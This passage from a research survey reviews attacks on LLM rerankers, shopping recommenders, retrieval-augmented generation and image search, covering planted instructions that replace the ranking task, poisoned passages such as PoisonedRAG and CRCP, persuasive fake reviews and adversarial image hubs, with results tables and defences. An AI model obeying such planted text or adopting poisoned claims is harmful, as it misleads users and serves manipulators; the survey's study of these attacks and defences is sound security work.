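Larger models were generally more vulnerable, probably because they are better at following instructions, including the attacker's. The trend was fairly steady for Gemma 3 but irregular for Qwen3, whose smallest version was the most vulnerable of all to task replacement in pairwise ranking. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma resisted most attacks, but it often failed to follow the ranking instruction and ranked worse than BM25 even without an attack.

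Flan-T5 was the exception in pairwise and setwise ranking, where its two versions, with 0.8 and 3 billion parameters, picked the attacked passage only about 3% of the time on average. In listwise ranking, they produced no valid output even without an attack. Yin and colleagues suggest that Flan-T5's architecture protects it, because a separate encoder reads the whole prompt in both directions before the model starts to answer. They didn't test this explanation. Flan-T5 is also older than the other models and was trained differently, which could matter just as much.

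The instructions usually worked better at the end of a passage than at the start, unlike a pasted query, which usually works best at the start. Placement made little difference to most models in pairwise ranking, but in setwise ranking the end often had an advantage of 10 to 20 percentage points. The attacks also seem to weaken as documents get longer, possibly because instructions of a fixed length take up a smaller share of the text. Among the BEIR datasets Yin and colleagues tried, the attacks worked best on DBpedia, whose documents average 50 words, and less well on Touché-2020, whose documents average 292.

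### What happens to a full results list

Yin and colleagues then had each model rerank BM25's top 100 passages for the TREC 2019 queries, comparing four at a time. They added the instructions to every candidate that assessors had judged non-relevant, but not to the relevant ones. The table gives nDCG@10, which was 0.506 for BM25 alone. This test did not include GPT-4.1-mini.

| Model | No attack | Task replaced, at end | Task replaced, at start | Criterion redefined, at end | Criterion redefined, at start |
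| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

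Llama 3.3's score fell from 0.729 to between 0.07 and 0.30, so skipping reranking would have worked much better. Larger models lost more partly because they started with higher scores, but they also lost a larger share of their scores. Averaged over the four attacks, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma lost 40% of its score and the 27-billion-parameter one lost 76%.

This is a stress test, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge, because few attackers could identify and edit all the non-relevant candidates for a query. One attacker with one page can't lower nDCG@10 nearly as much. If the top ten results are all equally relevant and a non-relevant injected page takes first place, pushing each of them down one position, the score falls from 1 to 0.78.

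The attacker, though, wants first place. When a setwise ranker arranges 100 candidates in a heap and compares four at a time, a passage at the bottom must win four comparisons to come first. If the comparisons were independent and the passage won each at the rate in the first table, task replacement would take it to the top 66% of the time on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 99% of the time on Llama 3.3. Neither study tested one injected passage in an otherwise clean list of 100.

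The closest test is a small one by Qian and colleagues on ordinary web pages. They took Google's top ten pages for each of ten queries, had an older Llama 3 model rerank them, and inserted instructions redefining relevance into the page it ranked last. Across 11 versions of the ranking prompt, that page moved an average of 2.1 to 4.7 places with the 8-billion-parameter model, but only 0.8 to 2.3 with the 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model was more robust here, contrary to the main results. The sample is tiny, and the larger model's averages are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests that they cover only eight queries. Still, the test shows that near-perfect success on short passages may not carry over to full web pages.

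### Promoting products in LLM recommendations

Related attacks target shopping assistants and chatbots that read several pages and recommend products. Yin and colleagues trace this work to three studies from 2024. Kumar and Lakkaraju optimized a string of text that made a language model recommend a product more often when added to the product's page, though the string could be unreadable. Pfrommer and colleagues used a language model to write more natural text and refine it over many attempts. Nestaas and colleagues wrote instructions by hand, including some that suppressed competitors, and showed that they worked on deployed search products.

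Two attacks from 2025 tried to make optimized text less conspicuous. StealthRank, by Tang and colleagues, defines an "energy" $E$ that is low when the product ranks well and the text is fluent. It searches for low-energy text with a method called Langevin dynamics, which in outline repeats the step

$$y_{t+1}=y_t-\eta\,\nabla E(y_t)+\varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is a numerical version of the text, $\eta$ is the step size and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise that helps the search escape dead ends. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) introduces RAF, which selects tokens in two stages using the model's gradients. The paper tests RAF on a simplified reranking pipeline and says that its effect on real systems remains unproven.

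The order in which a model reads the products can also change its ranking, which makes attacks hard to compare. *GEO-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 15 manipulation methods, therefore takes the median rank over ten random orders.

Much of the newer work replaces instructions with reasons to prefer a product. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, tested an existing attack called CORE, which appends either a step-by-step argument for the product or invented customer reviews. It then rewrites the text for up to five rounds, stopping if the product ranks first. With GPT-4o-mini ranking ten candidates, the product was in the top three for 16.5% of queries before the attack, 47.0% with the argument and 66.7% with the reviews.

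Added text can raise a document's rank even if it contains no commands. In *ANTIDOTE*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) added generic praise that contained no facts to the reviews of products that two LLM rerankers had placed last. The more reviews they altered, the further the products rose. Bigdeli and colleagues found that CRAFT's added sentences, which also contain no commands, raised most of their target passages on RankZephyr.

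In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) compared claims with instructions on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They collected web pages for four travel and restaurant queries and chose a business to promote for each query and model. An attacking model could edit one page, and Claude then answered the query from the same pages in the same order. After each answer, the attacker learned the business's rank and could revise the edit, up to 20 times.

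The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials and in none of the 160 control runs with unedited pages. When the researchers replayed the successful edits in new sessions, it came first 80.5% of the time. In the four complete runs, which tried all 23 editing techniques, visible claims and ready-made rankings succeeded in 10 of 12 trials, while visible instructions succeeded in 2 of 12. In one run on Sonnet 5, broad praise failed, but invented review statistics in the style of those on competitors' pages worked.

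These results come from only eight combinations of query and model, and the attacker was free to lie. The tests also began with the page already in Claude's prompt, so they don't show how often such a page would get there.

### Newer models

No published study appears to have tested Qian and colleagues' two attacks on the strongest models of late 2026. Related studies of other recent models suggest that size no longer predicts vulnerability well. For the vegan-pizza query, Caville and colleagues replayed each successful edit on both Claude models, Haiku and the newer Sonnet, with identical pages. Edits developed against Haiku put the business first in every replay on Haiku but in only 17.5% of replays on Sonnet. Edits developed against Sonnet worked in 83.3% of replays on Sonnet and in every replay on Haiku.

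An injected instruction can lower the ranking of the product it is meant to promote. Paeng (2026), in *The Injection Paradox*, gave several models 40 Korean documents about wireless earbuds, four of them about a little-known product, and asked for a ranking. Adding an instruction to one of those four raised the share of trials in which GPT-4o-mini ranked the product in the top two from 17% to 40%. The same instruction cut this share from 54% to 8% with Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and hardly changed it with Claude Haiku 4.5.

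Paeng argues that Claude penalizes the whole brand, since the other three documents about it were unaltered. The evidence for this is much stronger for Opus than for Sonnet. When Paeng replaced the injected document with one about another brand, Opus put the product in its top two 28% of the time, compared with 8% with the injection. Sonnet's rate was 8% in both cases, so it may have ignored the injected page. If the brand-wide effect is real, a seller could harm a rival by planting an instruction in a page that appears to promote the rival's product.

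The evidence on newer GPT models is mixed. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of scientific papers. Injected instructions raised the scores of 67.7% of low-scoring papers with GPT-4o-mini, 76.0% with Gemini 3 Flash and only 9.5% with GPT-5.4. But when Paeng added an instruction to a product document and tripled the document's length, GPT-5.4 put the product in its top two 82% of the time, up from 24%. Paeng reports no test of the instruction alone on GPT-5.4, so the extra text may account for much of that increase.

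### Separating instructions from documents

One defence is to make the model treat document text only as material to be judged. Qian and colleagues propose a protected channel for the operator's instructions and training on examples of their attacks, but they test neither. No published study seems to have measured how well separating instructions from document text protects a search reranker.

General-purpose defences exist. *Reasoning Hijacking* (2026) describes prompts that warn the model about planted commands, enclose the untrusted text between delimiters and repeat the task after it. Its tests cover classification tasks such as spam detection. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) put a few special tokens before the model's input and optimize the tokens' vectors to make the model resist injected instructions. They report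 that this protects about as well as retraining the model. Ranking could be harder to defend, because one prompt may contain 20 untrusted documents whose content the model has to compare closely.

The closest test of instruction separation comes from product recommendation. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGEO*, rewrote sellers' pages to promote products that didn't meet the shopper's needs, then added different defences to the prompt. The table shows how often the flawed product reached the top three, averaged over eight realistic kinds of manipulation.

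| Condition | Gemma 4 (31B) | Qwen3.6 (27B) | Devstral Small 2 (24B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthful page | 3.4% | 8.1% | 12.7% |
| Manipulated page, no defence | 79.6% | 78.3% | 90.9% |
| Ignore commands in sources | 77.4% | 81.3% | 90.5% |
| Require clear support for claims | 64.5% | 67.3% | 88.2% |
| Check evidence for and against claims before ranking | 49.9% | 39.1% | 73.2% |

Telling the model to ignore commands barely helped, but only two of the eight manipulations contained commands. The other six misled the model with selective comparisons, irrelevant citations or missing caveats, so even perfectly separating instructions from document text would not have stopped them. Having the model check the evidence first helped most, but the flawed products still did far better than they did with truthful pages.

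Spotting an injection doesn't guarantee a fair ranking either. In one of Paeng's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had to check each document for an injection before ranking the products. It identified the injected document every time and usually stated that it would judge the product on its merits, but it put that product in the top two in only 4% of trials. The figure was 72% when Opus reasoned step by step about clean documents. The most effective prompt, which listed the product features to compare and didn't mention injections, brought the figure back up to 36%, still below Opus's original 54%.

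An operator can also screen pages before ranking. Yu and colleagues use a language model to detect persuasive devices, such as attacks on named competitors, and simpler checks to detect unnatural text and inflated relevance. Their system caught 89.6% of CORE's arguments and 96.2% of its invented reviews, while flagging 1.2% of honest texts. It caught only 22% of 1,776 published StealthRank texts. Those texts contained no persuasion, so only the perplexity check for unnatural text caught any of them.

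A simpler precaution is to choose a ranker that is less likely to follow instructions in documents. In Yin and colleagues' tests, the attacks didn't appreciably lower Flan-T5-XL's nDCG@10, which was 0.695 without an attack, about 0.03 below Llama 3.3's. Flan-T5-XL may still be vulnerable to other attacks, since pasting the query into a document easily fools MonoT5, a reranker from the same model family.

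## From a poisoned passage to a wrong answer in retrieval-augmented generation

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages that a search step puts in its prompt. Users of a RAG chatbot often see only the finished answer, so they can't skip a suspicious passage as they could on a results page. An attacker who plants a passage therefore wants to change the answer, which takes more than getting the passage ranked highly.

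### Four steps from passage to answer

Suppose the rice-cooker shop publishes a page claiming that reheated rice is safe only if it was cooked in the shop's own cooker, and wants chatbots to repeat this. The page has to get through four steps:

1. The system splits documents into short chunks and indexes each one separately. At least one chunk must contain the claim and still match the question.
2. The retriever must include that chunk among its candidates.
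3. A reranker, if there is one, reorders the candidates, and the system cuts the list to the few that fit in the prompt. The chunk must make the cut.
4. The model must adopt the claim, even if other passages in the prompt contradict it.

Each step depends on the one before, so the overall success rate is a product of conditional rates:

$$P(\text{success})=P(C)\cdot P(R\mid C)\cdot P(K\mid R)\cdot P(A\mid K)$$

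Here $C$ means that a usable chunk survives splitting, $R$ that the retriever finds it, $K$ that it reaches the prompt, and $A$ that it makes the model give the attacker's answer. If the four rates are 90%, 80%, 70% and 75%, the attack succeeds 38% of the time, even though no single step stops more than 30% of attempts. Some AI agents look up stored memories by embedding similarity, so a planted memory must pass the same retrieval and generation steps.

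### PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) is an early attack on both retrieval and generation. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then plants five short texts meant to make the system give that answer. The retriever must return each text for the question (the retrieval condition), and a model must give the false answer when that text is its only source (the generation condition).

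A text that closely resembles the question may not contain the false answer, so the attack builds the two parts separately and joins them:

$$P=S\oplus I$$

A language model writes $I$, a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer. The attacker checks that a model reading only this passage gives that answer, and asks for a new passage if it doesn't. This took fewer than three attempts on average. An attacker without access to the retriever uses the question itself as $S$ (query injection). An attacker with the retriever's weights starts from the question and improves it with HotFlip, which takes about 26 seconds per text.

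Zou and colleagues tested 100 factual questions from each of three datasets, using Contriever as the retriever and Google's PaLM 2 as the language model. The model received the top five passages for each question. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of those five passages that the attacker had planted, and the second is the percentage of questions that got the false answer.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
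| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question alone | 100 / 3 | 100 / 6 | 100 / 2 |
| Zhong and colleagues' optimized passages | 99 / 1 | 100 / 1 | 97 / 3 |
| False passage alone | 48 / 69 | 99 / 100 | 36 / 57 |
| Instruction to give the false answer | 73 / 62 | 99 / 93 | 75 / 71 |
| Question plus false passage | 96 / 97 | 100 / 99 | 89 / 91 |
| Optimized text plus false passage | 100 / 97 | 100 / 94 | 94 / 90 |

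The first two rows show that filling the prompt with planted text achieves almost nothing if the text doesn't state the false answer. The last two show that access to the retriever's weights brought no real benefit, because pasting in the question already worked so well.

The conditions behind these success rates strongly favoured the attacker. The attacker planted five texts per question and the system retrieved five passages, so the model usually received nothing else. The tests therefore show little about what happens when genuine passages contradict the false ones. The attacker also knew the exact wording of each question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents a later attack under a harder test, with only one planted text per question.

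### Reused passages in a chat application

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested their GASLITE passages on OpenWebUI, a popular chat application that can answer from a user's own documents. They uploaded the seven Harry Potter books and inserted their ten existing Harry Potter passages, with the same negative message, at random places in the first book. They kept the application's default settings, with MiniLM as the retriever, and used GPT-4o-mini to write the answers.

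The attackers controlled neither the chunking nor the 20 test questions, which GPT-4 wrote. A planted passage was still among the three passages the model read for 65% of the questions, and 35% of the answers turned negative about Harry Potter. Without the optimized text, the same message reached the top three for 5% of the questions and turned no answers negative. The optimized passages often still worked when the application merged them with text from the book into one chunk.

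The planted text reached the prompt for 13 questions and changed the tone of seven of those answers (54%). The sample is small, and the planted text faced far less competition from seven books than it would in a web-sized collection. The attack also only had to make the model's tone more negative, which may be easier than making it state a particular falsehood.

### Attacks that fail after chunking and reranking

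Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, argue that most attacks look strong only because researchers test them without chunking or reranking. Attackers optimize a whole document, but the system scores its pieces. To measure how much of the attack survives the splitting, they define the signal retention rate:

$$\mathrm{SRR}=\frac{\max_{c}\,s(q,c)}{s(q,D)}$$

Retention is the retrieval score of a document's best chunk divided by the score of the whole document. With chunks of 128 characters, or about 20 words, PoisonedRAG's median retention was 0.32. According to Nie and colleagues, rerankers reliably promote a chunk only when retention is above about 0.70.

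They then compared four attacks on three datasets with six language models. The other two existing attacks were Joint-GCG, which uses gradients from both the retriever and the language model, and The RAG Paradox, which needs no access to either. The table gives the range of success rates across datasets and models.

| Attack | Retriever and language model only (%) | With chunking and reranking (%) |
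| --- | --- | --- |
| PoisonedRAG | 84–93 | 12–17 |
| The RAG Paradox | 85–94 | 14–24 |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96 | 27–37 |
| CRCP | 90–96 | 89–96 |

CRCP is their own attack, and it plans for the whole pipeline. It writes a document as a series of passages that each make sense alone, mention the topic and support the false answer. It then adjusts the words to maximize, over several ways of splitting the document,

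$$\lambda_1 s_r(q,c)+\lambda_2 s_{rr}(q,c)+\lambda_3\,\mathrm{coh}(q,c)-\lambda_4\,\big|s_r(q,c)-s_r(q,\tilde c)\big|$$

The first two terms are the retriever's and the reranker's scores for a chunk $c$. The third rewards chunks whose words are all close in meaning to the query. The last penalizes chunks whose score changes when their boundaries shift slightly, which turns $c$ into $\tilde c$. The attacker needs open models of the same kind as the target's to compute these scores.

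With only the retrieval term, success on Natural Questions with GPT-4o was 14.2%, about the same as for PoisonedRAG, compared with 92.2% for the full method. Success fell further without the coherence term (to 43.4%) than without the reranker term (to 55.8%), although Nie and colleagues call the reranker term the most important. CRCP also weakened with very small chunks. With 128-character chunks, it succeeded 80–86% of the time if the system embedded each chunk separately and 70–77% with "late chunking", where the model processes the whole document before splitting it, so that each chunk's vector also reflects the surrounding text.

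PoisonedRAG's near-total failure is harder to explain. A question plus 30 words is about 230 characters, so a 512-character chunk should hold the whole text. Yet Nie and colleagues' figures imply a median retention of about 0.71 at that size, so they may have used longer documents. One of their rerankers was monoT5, which Tamber and Lin found easy to fool with a pasted query. The results are good evidence that an attack can become much less effective between retrieval and the answer, but weaker evidence that this usually happens to short false passages with the question pasted in front.

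### Seven product attacks, end to end

*Can It Reach the Generator?* follows seven attacks through a product-recommendation system. A retriever picks ten products from an Amazon shopping dataset, an LLM reranker orders them, and a language model recommends three of the top five. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model both reranks and recommends. The attacks start from products that rank tenth without manipulation, too low to reach the recommender.

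With the same ten products in every test, adding the reranker raised the attacks' average success rate by 16.5 percentage points, because it moved the altered products up the list before the recommender processed it. Cutting the list to five products then lowered the average by 4.6 points. The success rate of Pfrommer and colleagues' attack fell by 17 points, because its products often ranked sixth to tenth.

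In a second test, the researchers put the altered product back into the collection and ran retrieval again. The next table averages results over BM25 and a dense retriever, with 400 altered products per attack. The columns from "Retrieved" to "Recommended" are the last three factors of the chain, and "Whole chain" is those three multiplied together. The final column shows the success rate when the researchers forced the altered product into the candidate list, so it had to get past only the reranker and recommender.

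| Attack | Retrieved (%) | Of those, in top five (%) | Of those, recommended (%) | Whole chain (%) | Retrieval guaranteed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CORE, argument | 95 | 71 | 79 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| CORE, invented reviews | 92 | 66 | 76 | 46.8 | 55.0 |
| Pfrommer and colleagues | 88 | 49 | 94 | 40.3 | 56.8 |
| Instruction redefining relevance | 59 | 35 | 72 | 14.8 | 43.5 |
| RAF | 77 | 5 | 50 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
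| StealthRank | 77 | 6 | 21 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Kumar and Lakkaraju | 71 | 3 | 33 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The instruction redefining relevance lost the most at retrieval. Its wording is the same for every product, so it dilutes the product description and weakens the match with the query. CORE's argument did slightly better when it had to pass retrieval, because its text repeats the shopper's query several times, which raises its retrieval score. The retrieval losses might be smaller if the reranker received 100 candidates instead of ten.

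The three attacks at the bottom of the table use gradients, and almost all of their products failed at the reranker. They did about as badly when the researchers guaranteed retrieval, so retrieval can't explain the failure, and they still did poorly when the researchers skipped the reranker too. The researchers optimized these attacks against the same Qwen3 model that made the recommendations, so a mismatch between models doesn't explain the failure either. The study covers only this model and one shopping dataset, where each product is a title and a few bullet points.

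### Why starting in the model's prompt misleads

Many studies put the attacked text straight into the model's prompt, as Caville and colleagues did in their tests on Claude. This measures only $P(A\mid K)$, the last factor in the chain, and leaves out the chance that the text is never retrieved. For example, the success of the instruction redefining relevance fell from 43.5% to 14.8% once the altered product had to pass retrieval.

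*Can It Reach the Generator?* concludes that tests of this kind substantially overstate the danger, but its figures are more mixed. When the recommender received all ten products, with the altered one in tenth place and no reranking, CORE's argument succeeded 30.5% of the time, compared with 53.5% through the whole chain. The figures for the invented reviews were 30.2% and 46.8%. Skipping the early steps made both attacks look weaker because it left out the reranker, which would have moved the altered product up the list.

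Guaranteeing retrieval can also understate an attack's success. With the dense retriever, CORE's argument succeeded 55.0% of the time for products that started in sixth place when retrieval was guaranteed, and 75.5% when it was not.

The order of the products also matters. When products carrying the instruction that redefines relevance were moved from sixth to tenth place in the input, the reranker put 83.8% of them in its top three, up from 49.2%, but the recommender chose 21.5%, down from 27.2%. A test that fixes the product's place in the prompt therefore gives it an advantage or a handicap that it might not have in the real system.

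Multiplying a retrieval rate from one study by a success rate from another can give the wrong overall success rate. Suppose half of the questions are about obscure subjects, where a planted passage reaches the prompt 80% of the time and, once there, changes the answer 80% of the time. For the other half, whose subjects are covered by many good pages, both rates are 20%. Each rate averages 50%, which suggests an overall success rate of 25%. The true rate is 34%, the average of 64% and 4%, because most passages that reach the prompt are on obscure subjects, where they are also more likely to change the answer. The rate of changed answers therefore has to be measured on passages that reached the prompt.

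### One fluent passage per question

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) tests an attacker who plants a single readable passage for each question. The attacker starts with the top-ranked genuine passage and changes several words at a time, keeping the passage close to the question and its perplexity under 50. A language model then adds a sentence stating the false claim in the same style.

Editing the passage before adding the false claim helps it rank higher. When Qian added the claim to the unedited passage, the passage reached the top ten for only 38.2% of questions, compared with 84.6% for the full attack.

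Qian also reran four older attacks with one planted text per question, on a collection of 361,000 Wikipedia passages built around Natural Questions. Contriever retrieved the passages, and Llama-2-7B-Chat answered from the top five. GPT-4 judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim.

| Attack | In top ten (%) | Answer contains the false claim's words (%) | Answer endorses the claim (%) | Perplexity |
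| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhong and colleagues | 72.3 | 51.2 | 38.4 | 847 |
| GASLITE | 76.8 | 58.7 | 44.1 | 39 |
| PoisonedRAG | 78.6 | 64.3 | 48.2 | 413 |
| Joint-GCG | 81.2 | 78.4 | 62.8 | 156 |
| SilentRetrieval | 84.6 | 68.9 | 57.5 | 32 |

PoisonedRAG's 48.2% is about half of the 97% in the original study. Part of the gap comes from the stricter measure, since the original counted any answer containing the false claim's words as a success. Most of the rest probably comes from planting one text instead of five.

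SilentRetrieval's main advantage is that its passages look normal. Their average perplexity was 32, close to the 28 of genuine passages. Ten annotators with experience in language research flagged 14.7% of them as suspicious, compared with 7.3% of genuine passages, 56.7% of passages from PoisonedRAG and 83.3% of those from Zhong and colleagues' attack.

The answer figures are more reliable as comparisons than as absolute rates. When Qian planted the edited passage without the false claim, GPT-4 still classified 21.3% of the answers as endorsing the claim. Zhong and colleagues' gibberish, which isn't written to support any claim, scored 38.4% here but only 1% in Zou and colleagues' tests. Some of the apparent successes must therefore have a cause other than the planted claim, such as errors by the model or the judge. The comparison may also understate the effectiveness of GASLITE, whose passages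 ranked first for every known query on Contriever in Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests. Its low perplexity here suggests that Qian used one of its more fluent and less effective variants.

SilentRetrieval held up fairly well against a reranker. A MiniLM cross-encoder cut its top-ten rate from 84.6% to 73.2% and its answer rate from 57.5% to 46.8%. When the attacker included that reranker's score in the optimization, the rates recovered to 79.4% and 51.2%. The passages also reached the top ten for an average of 64.7% of questions on five retrievers they weren't written for, including two commercial embedding models. Li and colleagues found almost no transfer between retrievers, but their passages were meaningless strings aimed at unknown queries, whereas a readable passage about the right subject has meaning that any good retriever will detect.

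A larger collection weakened the attack. Qian added Wikipedia passages in stages, and tested the largest collections on a sample of 1,500 questions.

| Passages in collection | In top ten (%) | Answer endorses the claim (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 86.4 | 59.8 |
| 361,000 | 84.6 | 57.5 |
| 1 million | 81.4 | 53.4 |
| 10 million | 77.8 | 46.2 |
| 21 million | 74.2 | 41.5 |

The drop in retrieval of planted passages explains only part of the decline in wrong answers. If a planted passage in the top ten had stayed as persuasive as it was in the smallest collection, the wrong-answer rate in the largest would have been about 51%. Qian suggests that more genuine passages in the prompt diluted the false claim. Some planted passages may also have slipped from the top five, which the model reads, to ranks six to ten, which still count towards the top-ten rate.

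When Qian rephrased the question, 32.3% of the successful attacks failed. The model's training sometimes protected it, and about 18% of the failed attacks involved well-established facts such as the speed of light. Qian tested four language models, all much weaker than those of late 2026. Newer models can probably answer more of the questions without retrieval, but people often use RAG for recent or private information that no model has learned, where this protection is weakest.

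## Adversarial images in image and document search

Many search systems also index photographs, product images and scanned pages. To match these with a typed query, an image-text retriever such as CLIP uses separate encoders to map text and images into the same embedding space. Training on captioned images pulls the vectors of each image and its caption together and pushes mismatched ones apart. The system can then search images the way a dense retriever searches passages.

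### Why pixels are easier to change than words

Gradients often predict the effect of a token swap badly, but they are reliable for pixels because each colour value can change by as little as one step out of 255. Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025) point out in *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* that an attacker can therefore apply gradients directly to the image.

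For a picture $x$ and a change $\delta$, the usual goal is

$$\max_{\delta}\ \cos\big(E(x+\delta),\,\bar e\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_i|\le\epsilon$$

Here $E$ is the image encoder and $\bar e$ is the mean embedding of a sample of queries, the same target as in the text attacks. The bound $\epsilon$ limits how far any colour value may move. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step

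$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\cos(E(x+\delta),\bar e)\big)\Big)$$

Each step moves every colour value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the similarity, and the clip function undoes any movement beyond the bound.

The bound can be small because a picture has so many values to change: a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Suppose each value runs from 0 to 1, and the similarity changes by an average of 0.00005 per unit change in a value (an invented figure). Moving one value by 16/255 in the right direction then raises the similarity by about 0.000003, but moving all of them in the right directions raises it by about 0.47. These rates change as the image changes, which is why PGD takes many small steps.

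### One picture for thousands of captions

Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, used this method to turn ordinary photos into hubs. Their main test used 5,000 photos from the MS COCO dataset and 25,000 captions as queries. They optimized a randomly chosen photo on 100 random captions, with $\epsilon=16/255$ and 1,000 steps. On ImageBind, a model that embeds text, images and audio together, the altered photo was the top result for 21,136 captions. Among natural hubs, which are unaltered photos that lie close to many captions, the highest count was 102.

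The table gives averages over 100 such hubs, each added to the collection alone.

| Model | Correct photo first, before (%) | Correct photo first, after (%) | Hub first (%) | Hub in top ten (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageBind | 48.4 | 10.9 | 85.1 | 99.0 |
| OpenCLIP, ViT version | 48.5 | 11.3 | 84.4 | 98.9 |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet version | 28.3 | 1.4 | 97.6 | 99.7 |
| AudioCLIP | 18.8 | 8.8 | 62.0 | 87.5 |

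The hub takes up only one place in the results, so ImageBind still had the correct photo in its top ten for 79.8% of captions, down from 81.0%. Halving the permitted change to 8/255 lowered the rate at which ImageBind ranked the hub first to 62.8%, and quadrupling the permitted change to 64/255 raised the rate only to 91.5%.

One picture can do this because genuine photos match their captions weakly. ImageBind places captions and photos in separate regions of its embedding space, which is known as the modality gap, and a photo's cosine with its own caption averages only 0.31. The mean of the caption embeddings has an average cosine of 0.45 with individual captions. The altered photo reaches 0.39, so on average it is closer to a caption than the caption's own photo is.

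When the queries are also photos, they lie in the same region of embedding space as the genuine results, and the attack works less well. On a set of bird photos, the hub ranked first for 4% to 20% of queries, depending on the model. It reached the top ten for 67% to 91%, but the collection had only 200 photos, so the top ten covered 5% of it. Even 5,000 photos is a small collection, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test a hub in a collection of millions.

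### Hubs for a single subject

A picture that tops the results for every search is easy to notice, so the rice-cooker shop would do better with a product photo that appears only in searches for pictures of cooked rice. Zhang and colleagues built such targeted hubs in two ways. Word hubs target all captions containing a chosen word, while cluster hubs target one of 1,000 groups of captions with similar embeddings. A single group might include both "mountain hiking" and "camping".

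They then tested a correction for natural hubs called Querybank Normalization (QB-Norm). The search operator keeps a bank of typical queries and rescales a photo's similarity $s(q,x)$ to

$$\tilde s(q,x)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,s(q,x)\big)}{\sum_{b}\exp\big(\beta\,s(b,x)\big)}$$

where $b$ runs over the bank queries closest to the photo and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. The system rescales only when a query's top result is a photo that also ranks highly for some query in the bank. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the percentage of captions for which the hub ranked first, and the second is the percentage for which it reached the top ten.

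| Hub | Captions tested | No correction | With QB-Norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universal | All | 85.1 / 99.0 | 0.0 / 12.2 |
| Word | Containing the word | 28.6 / 61.7 | 22.9 / 53.6 |
| Word | Unrelated | 0.2 / 0.7 | 0.0 / 0.3 |
| Cluster | In the cluster | 100.0 / 100.0 | 95.3 / 99.0 |
| Cluster | Unrelated | 8.6 / 18.4 | 0.1 / 7.6 |

QB-Norm works on universal hubs because they are close to almost every query in the bank, which makes the denominator large. A cluster hub, such as one for cooked rice, is close to few typical queries, so its score hardly changes. The correction even makes cluster hubs harder to notice, since it removes most of their appearances in unrelated searches.

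QB-Norm also takes a lot of computation, because the operator has to redo the calculations whenever someone adds a picture. If the operator updates them only periodically, new hubs stay uncorrected until the next update. With a faster variant, the universal hub reached the top ten for 45.2% of captions.

The success rates for word and cluster hubs are probably somewhat inflated, because Zhang and colleagues seem to have tested these hubs on the captions they used to build them. In a harder test, hubs were built from captions in three other datasets and tested on MS COCO captions. Cluster hubs still ranked first for 71.6% to 96.7% of the targeted captions, so an attacker with a narrow subject doesn't need real search logs. Universal hubs fell to between 4.8% and 35.8%.

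Simple image processing, such as compression or blurring, weakens the attack, but it also lowered the rate at which the correct photo ranked first by an average of 14.1% across the models. When the attacker included this processing in the optimization, a single hub image still ranked first for 24.6% of captions on ImageBind, down from 85.1%.

### Attacking an unknown image model

To test transfer, Zhang and colleagues optimized hubs on three of their four models at a time and tried them on the fourth. The hubs ranked first for about 76% of captions on ImageBind and on the ViT version of OpenCLIP, but for at most 0.2% on the other two. ImageBind is built on that OpenCLIP model's image encoder, so for those two targets the attacker had a near-copy of the target. A second attack used no surrogate and instead sent 100,000 requests to the target's embedding API. It worked on all four models, but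 its hubs reached the top ten for only 15% to 23% of captions.

They also attacked an example image-search application from Pinecone, a vector database company. The application used a private variant of CLIP, while the attackers had only a public version. Their hub ranked first for 7.5% of bird-photo queries and reached the top five for 31.7%, compared with the 2.5% expected for a random photo in this 200-photo collection. This test is more realistic than the others, but it used a tutorial application rather than a commercial search engine.

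### Search over page images

Some document search systems embed a screenshot of each page instead of extracting its text and tables. An attacker can therefore optimize the pixels even when the page is mostly text. Zhuang and colleagues attacked two such retrievers, DSE and ColPali, on 1.2 million screenshots of Wikipedia pages. One altered screenshot reached the top ten for 41.9% of unseen queries on DSE and 26.4% on ColPali. For small groups of known queries, every attempt produced a screenshot that ranked first.

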